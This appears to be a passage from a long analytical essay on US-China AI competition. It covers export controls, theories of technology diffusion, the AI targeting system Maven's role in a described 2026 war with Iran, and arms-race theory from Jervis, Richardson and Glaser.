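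### China's countermeasures

China has also restricted exports. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington announced its limits on high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips, optics and weapons. In April 2025 it answered Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made with them. Some carmakers outside China stopped production because they could not get magnets.

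Beijing went further in October 2025, after the United States extended its trade restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted ones. The new Chinese rules covered foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and required closer scrutiny for advanced chips and military AI. After Trump and Xi met on 30 October, China suspended these rules for a year, and the United States did the same with its ownership rule, which it had introduced only a month earlier. The US concession supports Doshi's view that rare earths give China real bargaining power.

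Rare earths do not directly help China make better chips. Using them as a weapon also has a drawback, because each restriction encourages other countries to open mines and refineries, just as American controls encourage China to build chip factories. China's advantage is that it may be able to cut off refined supplies more easily than other countries can replace them, at least for several years.

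In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on AI itself. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and later open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

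With these exemptions, the draft would do little to stop Americans from using today's Chinese models, but it would give Beijing a legal way to hold back later ones. A government that expected to be permanently behind would have less reason to create such a power, since a country that is catching up gains more from openness than it loses.

### Joint research

Controls and visa restrictions also discourage scientists from working together. Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues examined such collaboration in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024), using data on more than 350,000 AI scientists and five million papers. Most AI scientists who moved to China came from the United States, and most who moved to the United States came from China. Those who moved often kept working with colleagues in the country they had left, although joint US-China papers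 remained fairly rare.

AlShebli and colleagues then compared joint papers with similar ones involving only one of the two countries. The joint papers were cited more throughout the period studied. Meicen Sun concludes from this in *Winners Can't Take All in AI* (2025) that a winner-take-all strategy is self-defeating, because each country shrinks the total benefit by trying to take a larger share.

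The comparison makes obvious differences between the papers a less likely explanation for the result, but it does not prove that collaboration caused the additional impact. Better researchers may find foreign partners more easily, and teams may save their most promising ideas for international projects. A paper with authors in both countries also has two groups of colleagues likely to read and cite it. A more convincing study would follow scientists who lost their partners because of a sudden change in visa or funding rules and compare them with similar scientists who kept theirs.

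US-China collaboration may improve published research, but frontier companies keep many of their most valuable methods secret. Ending the collaboration might therefore slow AI science in both countries without changing which one has the best model.

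## How a technical lead becomes national power

A better AI model makes a country stronger only when its companies, public services and armed forces use it. The country that invents a technology is not always the one that uses it best. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, but by the Second World War the United States and Japan were much better at fighting with them.

A lead of a few months is easy to lose during adoption. Suppose an American laboratory develops a new ability six months before any Chinese laboratory does, but the American armed forces take three years to adopt it and China's take two. China would then have it in service six months before the United States.

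### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the fullest case for judging countries by adoption in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries. According to that theory, the first country to master such an industry earns large profits until others learn to copy it, which fits the idea of AI development as a race.

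Ding thinks power shifts mainly through general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer. In Wellisz's (2024) summary of the argument, a country rises by spreading such a technology across many industries, and dominating a few is not enough. Diffusion, which here means the spread of a technology through one country's economy, usually takes decades.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) describes a general-purpose technology as one that has great potential for improvement, has many different uses in many industries, and depends on changes in other technologies for its benefits. Screws do not qualify because nearly every industry needs them, but only to fasten things together.

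The third characteristic explains much of the delay. Early factories ran all their machines from one steam engine through a system of shafts and belts. Owners who simply replaced the steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor, which meant changing how power moved through the whole factory.

Changes like this need a lot of competent people. Ding calls the schools, training and professional standards that produce them "skill infrastructure". A few brilliant scientists may be enough to invent a general-purpose technology, but a country needs many ordinary engineers to adapt it for mines, banks and hospitals. A country could therefore win most scientific prizes and still gain less than a rival with better technical colleges.

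### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tests the theory on three periods, starting with Britain's industrial revolution, from about 1780 to 1840. He emphasises the spread of iron machinery through many trades, whereas leading-sector accounts emphasise cotton textiles, which Britain dominated. France had elite engineering schools and scientists at least as good as Britain's. Britain's advantage was its many mechanics who could build, install and repair machines, many of whom learned through apprenticeships, local technical societies and evening classes. The timing also supports the theory, because Britain's productivity did not pull ahead of its rivals' until decades after the most famous inventions.

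Before 1914, the United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy, although leading-sector theory would have favoured Germany, which dominated synthetic dyes and was very strong in electrical equipment. Ding credits machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that workers could assemble products from interchangeable parts. American manufacturers used these tools to make guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Germany had the best chemists, while the United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, many at colleges founded with federal land grants.

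Doshi emphasises another plausible explanation, the size of the American market. The United States had both the bigger market and the wider base of engineers, so its success cannot show which mattered more.

The third case is Japan, which by the late 1980s was making about half the world's semiconductors and most of its memory chips. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it never matched American productivity. Ding's explanation is that American companies in all kinds of industries made better use of computers, because universities in the United States expanded computer science much faster. However, Japan's property and stock markets also crashed in the early 1990s, and the long banking crisis that followed would have held the country back even if its universities had expanded computer science as quickly.

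Three cases in two centuries is a small sample, and a period's general-purpose technology is easier to identify in hindsight. Even so, the cases are serious evidence against the idea that inventing first is enough. In two of them, the country that led the most celebrated new industries did not end up as the leading country. In none of them did the leading country's success stop others from using the technology and growing richer too.

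### What armed forces need to change

Economic growth eventually pays for military power, but armed forces also have to adopt new technology themselves. Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that their ability to do this depends on money and organisational change. The financial side includes whether civilian industry shares the cost, while organisational change can mean new training, new tactics and different officers in charge. Horowitz expects armed forces to change more easily if they spend a lot on experiments, define their purpose broadly and have not had decades to form fixed habits.

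| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | Who adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Very few navies |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Lower | A few states that could afford them |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Mostly newer militant groups |

Britain's trouble with carriers was partly organisational. For most of the interwar period, the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft, and many admirals saw planes mainly as scouts for battleships.

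AI software is cheap for an army that can buy what companies have already developed, but using it well may require changing who makes decisions and how quickly. In Horowitz's terms, organisation is then a bigger obstacle than money, so a rich country could lose out to a poorer one that is readier to change.

Ding and Dafoe are more optimistic about established leaders than some scholars, including Horowitz. Those scholars had suggested that general-purpose technologies spread quickly to weaker countries, because private companies develop them and the cost of entry is fairly low. Ding and Dafoe answer that an army can buy one electric generator but cannot electrify itself without engineers, suppliers and power stations in the civilian economy. They call this the industrial dependency hypothesis.

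Ding and Dafoe's main evidence is the military history of electricity. Inventors developed the dynamo in 1871 and the steam turbine generator in 1884, but armed forces took decades to adopt electricity widely for searchlights, radio, submarine propulsion and aiming guns. Electricity also made factories more productive, so they could make more weapons. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. They argue that this kept Russia from taking full advantage of electrification. They compare this with submarines, a narrower technology. Russia had one of the world's larger submarine fleets by 1914, so general military backwardness does not fully explain its trouble with electrification.

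China is in a much better position with AI than Russia was with electricity. It has strong AI companies, plenty of engineers and more factories than any other country. If the industrial dependency hypothesis is right, most of the world's armies would have trouble, but China's would have trouble only where its industry is weak, above all in advanced chips.

### What a rival can copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, published in early 2019, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that imitating them no longer saves time or money. Many scholars of international relations used to assume that rising countries enjoy an "advantage of backwardness", because they can use the leader's research without paying for it. Gilli and Gilli think the growth in complexity explains why Germany could build battleships comparable to Britain's Dreadnought before the First World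 War, while China struggled a century later to make jet fighters as good as America's, even with cyber espionage and a globalised economy.

Gilli and Gilli's best example is the jet engine. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) points out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. Engineers reach that standard partly through know-how they pick up on the job and never write down. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

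China has since made progress. In September 2025 its navy showed a stealth fighter, the J-35, taking off from its newest aircraft carrier with an electromagnetic catapult. Difficult technology can delay a determined country for many years without stopping it permanently.

An AI model is much easier to copy than a jet engine, because a copy of its weights works exactly as well as the original. Advanced chips are much more like jet engines, which is why China has caught up much further in models than in chipmaking. A military AI system falls somewhere in between, because a rival could steal the model but would still need its own sensors, intelligence records, communications and trained staff.

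### Who is adopting AI faster

The newest American figures suggest that AI use is widespread but light. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites a Census Bureau survey in which a quarter of all businesses, but more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, use AI, so it is still much more useful in some industries than in others. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. Gallup's 53% is higher than the Census Bureau's figure partly because the Census Bureau counts businesses, so a corner shop counts as much as a company with 100,000 employees.

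There is no comparable figure for China, so nobody can say with confidence which economy is adopting AI faster. The China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, over a third of the population, but that includes people who use it only for personal tasks such as finding recipes. The AI Plus programme aims for more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027, but that target is little evidence of what companies do now.

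Ding expects the United States to do better than China. ChinaTalk's interview with him, *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, describes his 2023 finding that China is much worse at spreading technology through its economy than people usually assume. He also thinks American universities are better placed to supply AI skills to every industry. By his count, several times as many American universities as Chinese ones met a basic standard in AI research.

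China has since made adoption the centre of its AI policy. Its heavy investment in industrial robots suggests that its manufacturers are willing to change how they work, although many factory robots repeat fixed movements and need no advanced AI. China could easily adopt AI faster than the US in factories and more slowly in offices. Whether Ding's forecast holds would then depend on which kind of work AI improves more.

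The two countries' armed forces are even harder to compare. China's military calls its adoption of AI *zhinenghua*, or "intelligentisation". China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so its officers have had little chance to find out which systems work in combat, and far less than American officers have had.

### Maven and the war in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and American forces relied heavily on an AI targeting system called Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon started the project in 2017 to search drone footage for militant hideouts. The software company Palantir has since turned it into the Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications. It identifies possible targets, ranks them and suggests which unit should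 attack with which weapons. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.

The Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status, only in March 2026. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. The project took nine years to become a permanent programme, which is quick by military standards but much longer than a lead of a few months in models.

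American forces in Iran hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by Patricia Brennan, an air force officer, collects commanders' accounts of the time AI saved. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Another commander said threat warnings now reached aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

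Such speed leaves less time to check each target. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, calculates that hitting about 500 targets a day leaves just under three minutes to review each. This somewhat understates the time available, since several teams can review targets at once and planners can prepare some before a war. But the air force hopes eventually to hit 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave less than four seconds for each. No realistic number of reviewers could examine them properly at that rate.

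On the first day, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other counts range from about 150 to more than 170. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards facility, and American military records still listed the school's site as belonging to the Guards.

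People who have spoken about the investigation into the Minab school strike disagree about AI's part in it. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. In July, sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings, built into the Pentagon's own targeting software, that old intelligence needed rechecking (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

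Bloomberg's sources gave AI a larger role. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), they said that Maven recommended the site and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the school, partly because of staff cuts. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

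These accounts are mostly consistent. People failed to update a record, software passed the mistake along quickly, and other people did not catch it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that checking the answer afterwards matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. The military had attached a very fast system to old records and a weakened review process, much as factory owners once attached electric motors to their old shafts and belts.

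Armed forces can learn from such failures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Cooper's command has tightened its procedures and now also uses AI to check intelligence. But Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) finds no evidence so far that Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians.

It is also unclear how much power this speed produced. Cooper said his forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to act beyond its borders. But nearly nine months into the war, O'Connor found that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers, and that the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. In July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington he was running out of targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thinks leaders have confused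 speed and scale with victory.

Iran should have been an easy case for turning a technical lead into power, since it had no nuclear weapons and nothing like America's AI. The result counts against the idea that better AI quickly lets one country impose its will on another. But it is weaker evidence about AI than about bombing, which often fails to make governments give in. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition sent in an army as well as bombing. Maven also provides little evidence about what a superintelligence could do by other means, such as hacking a country's weapons to disable them.

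### Whether AI could spread faster

The best objection to Ding is that AI might do much of the work of adoption itself. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, explain itself in ordinary language and adjust to each user, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. A business might then need fewer engineers to benefit from AI. AI also reaches customers over the existing internet, while electricity first needed power stations and cables.

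Electric motors took about four decades after the first central power stations opened to supply half the mechanical power in American factories. AI reached a quarter of American businesses within about four years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But that figure includes businesses that use AI just to draft emails, whose work may hardly have changed. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. Most companies may still be at the stage of the early factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but didn't reorganize their work.

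Maven offers some support for each side. Developers connected Anthropic's Claude to it in late 2024, and about 15 months later American forces were using the two together in a major war. Klare reports that when the government barred Anthropic for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, it recruited OpenAI and others as replacements. So a new model can enter service quickly once the system around it exists. But building that system took most of a decade, and AI did not correct its records or determine how many people should check its targets.

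AI that automates research raises a different problem for Ding's theory. At first, an intelligence explosion would require only the laboratory itself to adopt the AI, and the laboratory already has the engineers and chips. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories would not delay it. The delays would come afterwards. They would be shortest in cyberspace, where an attack needs no factory, and longest for anything that requires mines, machine tools and trained crews.

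Faster adoption would not necessarily help the leading country. If AI becomes easy for anyone to use, America's better supply of engineers matters less, and Chinese companies can put open-weight models to work just as quickly. The leader would benefit only if it kept its best systems to itself while spreading them through its own economy and armed forces. But a system becomes harder to keep from a rival as more soldiers, officials and factory managers use it.

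## What the theory of arms races predicts

A country that turns AI into military power has to expect its rival to respond, and the response may cancel the gain or leave both countries worse off. Researchers in security studies have examined arms build-ups for about a century. They can explain well how a build-up gets out of control, but they have weaker evidence on whether it leads to war.

### Attack, defence and the security dilemma

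No world government protects states from one another, so each has to protect itself. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains how this can set even peaceful countries against each other. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. That navy could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever the British intended.

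Jervis argued that the severity of this dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether countries can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If a country can offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces with less than a dollar of defences, a build-up tends to die down, because each response is smaller than the move that provoked it. If attack is cheaper, or if striking first gives a large advantage, both countries have to arm heavily and react quickly. Forts are easy to identify as defensive because they cannot invade a neighbour, but a tank can lead an invasion or help stop one.

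| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Most dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | A security dilemma, but peaceful states can often all be reasonably safe |
| **They look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may still pay | Safest: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons |

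Jervis thought that most periods of history belong in the top right. Europe before 1914 was closer to the top left, largely because its leaders wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage. Trenches and machine guns had given defenders an overwhelming advantage, but the leaders had seen Bismarck win quick wars and expected attackers to keep winning.

Jervis's second variable is whether countries can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and with AI this is difficult. The model that helped Firefox's developers repair their browser could have helped someone else break into it. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are used to design drugs or plan cyberattacks. Jervis says that when countries cannot judge each other by the kinds of weapons they buy, the amount they spend becomes important evidence. But most spending on AI is commercial, so even a very large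 increase is little evidence of what a government intends.

The balance between attack and defence is harder to judge, because it varies from one use of AI to another. In cyberspace, the advantage may go to whichever side gets a powerful model first. In Ukraine, cheap drones inflict heavy losses on whichever army tries to advance. A targeting system like Maven, which speeds up attacks, probably favours whoever strikes first.

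Superintelligence would be different if it gave the winner a decisive advantage, because the winner could then disarm its rivals. People who expect this would in effect place the United States and China in the top left of the table, while those who expect AI to spread gradually, with neither side able to overpower the other, would place them in the top right. As in 1914, governments will act on what they believe about the technology, and they could overestimate or underestimate the advantage it brings.

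Jervis considered the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A country that can survive falling behind can afford to wait and see what its rival does. American officials debated whether the United States was in that position when they considered a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters replied that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, which left the disagreement unresolved.

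In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) uses a formal model to argue that a greater advantage for attackers can improve outcomes under certain conditions. Jervis's table is still useful for sorting the arguments about AI, but the table alone is not enough to predict how dangerous a given technology will be.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began writing equations about the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race treats each country's build-up as a reaction to the other's:

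dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change.
- k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms.
- a and b measure what Richardson called fatigue, the drag that comes from the cost of the arms a country already has.
- g and h stand for grievances, which would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons at all.

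The build-up levels off if ab is greater than kl, which means that fatigue outweighs fear. If the second country adds one unit of arms, the first will eventually want k/a more units, and the second will respond with l/b units for each of those. The second country's original unit therefore leads it to add another kl/ab units. Each round of additions is smaller than the last if kl/ab is less than one, and larger if it is more than one.

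In a simple example, two identical countries have a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 10, with time measured in years. With no arms, each builds at 10 units a year. The rate falls to 5 when both have 10 units and to zero when both have 20, because a reaction of 10 and a grievance of 10 balance a fatigue of 20. If both had 30 units, they would cut back. If k and l alone rise to 1.2, each country builds at 14 units a year when both have 20 units and at 30 a year when both have 100, and spending grows without limit.

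Because the condition multiplies the two reactions together, a calm country can make up for a nervous one. If k is 1.2 but l is only 0.5, the build-up stops with the nervous country at 55 units and the calm one at 37.5, both well above 20. This is relevant to AI because American leaders talk about a race to superintelligence much more than Chinese leaders do. As long as Beijing reacts weakly, Richardson's model gives some reason to expect an expensive competition rather than a runaway one.

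Slow reactions can upset an otherwise stable balance. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) studied a version of Richardson's model in which each country acts on old information about both arsenals. They found that the longest safe delay is a third of what an earlier researcher had calculated. For the stable example above, their formula gives a limit of about 1.05 years. With a longer delay, the two countries take turns overshooting, and the swings get bigger. AI has delays of this kind, because laboratories keep new models private for months and power stations take years to build. But their result is purely mathematical, and nobody has measured these numbers for the United States and China.

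### What the equations leave out

Nobody in Richardson's model makes a decision. He said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They include no budget that could run out and no choice to start a war or sign a treaty. Richardson took runaway growth to mean that war was likely, but a critic pointed out that bankruptcy would be a more natural interpretation.

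The basic model also has only two countries. Suppose three identical countries each have a fatigue of 1 and react to each of the others with a strength of 0.6. Any two of them alone would reach a stable balance. With all three, each country's total reaction is 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue, so the build-up never stops.

The equations also don't fit the data very well. Richardson tested them on the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew roughly as he expected. But Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reports that most surveys of later work find limited evidence of stable relationships like this between countries' military spending. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit the equations from 1962 to 1997, but stopped fitting around the time they tested nuclear weapons.

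Smith also notes that statistics cannot easily show why two countries' spending rises together. Each may fear the other, but it may also be that each has a powerful arms industry or that both fear someone else. An article in War on the Rocks accepts that states react to each other but denies that this is the main influence on their defence decisions. The causes are even harder to separate for AI. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that the leading companies want profits and are not building weapons. Google and Microsoft would have good reasons to compete by building data centres even if China had no AI industry, so a boom in both countries does not show that either is reacting to the other.

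### When a build-up makes sense

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Charles Glaser (2004) argues that researchers should first ask whether arming is the best way for a country to protect itself. If it is, the country should arm even if doing so might provoke a war, because its other options are worse. Glaser calls a build-up suboptimal if it does not suit the country's situation. Such a build-up leaves the country less safe and makes war more likely than necessary. A country might make this mistake because it misjudges its rival, or because a domestic interest, such as an arms company or a branch of the armed forces, has distorted its policy.

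Whether building more weapons helps depends on what the rival wants. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state with military strength and a clear show of resolve. An insecure state is harder to deal with because the same measures may frighten it into arming more. In Richardson's terms, a greedy state has a large grievance but may react only weakly to its rival's arms, while an insecure state reacts strongly. More weapons can therefore help against a greedy state, but an insecure one will match them.

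Whether an American build-up passes Glaser's test therefore depends on one's view of China. If Chinese leaders want to dominate other countries and will pursue superintelligence whatever America does, a build-up is rational. If they mostly want a strong economy and protection from American pressure, a declared race for dominance gives them a reason to compete harder. They may be both greedy and insecure, as great powers often are. American companies have invoked China to win contracts and lighter regulation, which is a warning sign by Glaser's standards, although a policy that benefits a company can also benefit the country.

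A government applying this test also has to consider restraint, which is easy to forget. Jervis found a British army memorandum from 1903 about whether to build a railway towards Seistan, a region on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. He concluded that if both built, Britain would spend a lot of money and be no better off, but that this was still much better than letting Russia build alone. He never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

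Glaser's theory is easier to apply to the past than to the present. A government has to decide before it knows its rival's motives, and the rival has good reason to claim that it is only defending itself. Restraint can provide some evidence, since a country that gives up weapons an aggressor would want is probably not an aggressor. This signal is harder to send with AI, because an aggressor would want the same chips that a peaceful country needs for its hospitals and factories.

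### Whether arms races lead to war

A 1979 study by the political scientist Michael Wallace seemed to show that arms races were extremely dangerous. He took 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 and measured how fast each side's military spending had been growing beforehand. He multiplied the two growth rates, so a dispute scored highly only if both countries had been arming quickly. When Paul Diehl re-examined the question in 1983 with a different measure and a different list of 86 disputes, most of the effect disappeared.

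| Study | Disputes that became wars after an arms race | Disputes that became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |

Part of the disagreement was about how to count wars. The First World War involved many pairs of enemies, and counting each pair as a separate case can turn one war into many. In *What Richardson Got Right (and Wrong) About Arms Races and War* (2020), Diehl calls Wallace's study severely flawed and says nobody could replicate it. Diehl was Wallace's opponent in this argument, but other researchers made similar criticisms. Diehl's own result is also fragile, because he found three wars among his 13 arms races, and about two would be expected if arms races made no difference.

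Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tested whether arms races make disputes more likely to escalate, using several measures of arms races and more than one set of disputes. It found that they do, but that the link was much weaker than Wallace had claimed.

All three studies looked only at disputes, so they could not count arms races that prevented one. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison instead studied pairs of rival states between 1816 and 1993, whether or not they were in a dispute. Rivals in an arms race were more likely than other rivals to have military disputes and to go to war. This is better evidence against the idea that arming keeps the peace, because successful deterrence would have appeared in their data as races without disputes.

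It is still unclear whether the races caused the wars. Countries arm when they expect to fight, so an arms race may be a symptom of a quarrel that would have ended in war anyway. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), Crescenzi and Diehl asked researchers to find out whether the relationship was direct, indirect or spurious. Diehl wrote in 2020 that people agreed arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but still disagreed about whether they are a cause of war or a symptom of conflict. Many wars also start without an arms race. Richardson noted that historians mentioned arms races for only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

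These results apply only loosely to the United States and China. Researchers mostly measured total military spending, which is a poor guide to AI, and many of their cases predate nuclear weapons, which may make arms races less likely to end in war. The type of race may also matter. In a 1958 essay on when arms races lead to war and when they replace it, Samuel Huntington thought a race for more weapons was more dangerous than a race for better ones, because growing arsenals increasingly strain both countries, while each new invention gives the side that is behind another chance to catch up. AI involves both kinds of race, since countries are accumulating millions of chips and new models replace old ones every few months.

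### Whether anyone won the great races of the past

The naval race between Britain and Germany is the classic example. Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who led the effort, believed that a fleet able to do serious damage to the Royal Navy would make Britain more accommodating. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which made all earlier battleships obsolete, including Britain's own. This gave Germany a chance to catch up, and Britain had to spend heavily to rebuild its lead.

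Britain won its naval race with Germany. By about 1912 Germany was putting more of its money into its army, and when war broke out in August 1914 Britain had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. This lead let Britain blockade Germany and keep its own supplies coming. But it did not prevent war or give Britain control over Germany, and more than 700,000 British servicemen died in the four years it took to win the war.

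Germany would probably have been safer without its fleet. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, pointed out that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Britain therefore had to respond, and fear of Germany also helped push it towards France and Russia. Tirpitz had a strategy, but it failed, and by Glaser's test his programme looks clearly suboptimal. *Arms Race*, an encyclopedia article, reports that researchers now put more emphasis on strategic calculation, even in the Anglo-German case. Historians used to explain such races mainly by fear and misperception.

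A country that expects to lose an arms race may risk war instead of giving up. According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, Hitler chose to risk a general war in 1939 because he accepted that his position would now weaken over time, as his rivals had greater resources and more spare capacity in their economies.

People who think the United States can win the AI race often prefer the Cold War as an example. In the first half of the 1980s, Ronald Reagan's administration raised the defence budget by about half after inflation. It also began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles with advanced technology, some of it in space. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. In *Victory* (1994), the writer Peter Schweizer credited the administration with a deliberate strategy that drove the Soviet economy to collapse.

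Many historians disagree. Archie Brown, an Oxford specialist in Soviet politics, gives most of the credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, whose ideas differed greatly from those of the other men who might have become leader in 1985. It is also hard to argue that Reagan's build-up forced the Soviet Union into ruinous military spending, because the CIA estimated that Soviet military spending grew slowly from the mid-1970s and did not jump sharply in response. Soviet scientists advised Gorbachev that countermeasures could defeat a missile shield for far less than the shield would cost.

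In 2000, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth took a position between these two, arguing that economic decline and the cost of competing with a much richer group of countries left Gorbachev with few attractive alternatives to retreat. Their explanation emphasizes decades of pressure more than Reagan's few years of extra spending. It also allows that Gorbachev's own choices mattered, because another leader might have tried to hold on for longer.

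Even on the most favourable reading, the Cold War gives limited support to the idea that the United States could exhaust China. The Soviet economy was never much more than half the size of America's, and the Soviet armed forces may have used about 15% of its output. China's economy is much closer in size to America's, and China spends a far smaller share of it on defence. The Cold War race also lasted more than 40 years, and Russia still had thousands of nuclear weapons when it ended. The United States had outlasted its rival, but it did not have the kind of decisive advantage that Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence.

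### Whether AI competition is an arms race

Several researchers reject the term "arms race" altogether. In 2019 Heather Roff, then at the University of Cambridge, argued that countries are competing to develop and use AI in every part of their economies, which "is not really an arms race". She warned that treating this competition as a military one could lead to policies that make real conflict more likely (quoted in Mecklin (2019), *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*). In *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, published in Foreign Policy, Pascal and Hwang (2019) asked what the countries were racing towards. They described AI as a bundle of techniques with uses from recognising objects to composing symphonies, and expected its military effects to be incremental for the foreseeable future.

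That forecast looks less certain after the war in Iran, where American forces used AI to help choose thousands of targets. But Maven mostly helped them use existing aircraft and missiles faster, which is close to what Pascal and Hwang meant by "incremental".

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre applied a stricter test, Wallace's definition, which requires two rivals of roughly comparable strength to increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at more than 10%, sometimes as high as 25%. Scharre found that the United States and China might qualify as rivals but that their spending on AI was far too small. One estimate put American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez,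 Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and called the rivalry an "adoption competition".

The result depends on which spending is counted. The Pentagon's requests for AI funding grew by around 31% a year between 2021 and 2024, faster than anything in Wallace's range, but from a small base and for only one part of the budget. The 2021 request is less than a fifth of the $5 billion estimate for the year before, which shows how much definitions of AI spending vary. Private investment is far larger, but as Scharre notes, most of it has nothing to do with weapons.

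Scharre calls the competition a security dilemma, and his main worry is speed. If one army lets machines make more decisions so that it can act faster, its opponents may feel they have to do the same, until battles move too fast for people to control. Similarly, automated trading has contributed to sudden stock market crashes. But nobody can halt two armies the way regulators can halt all trading when prices move too quickly.

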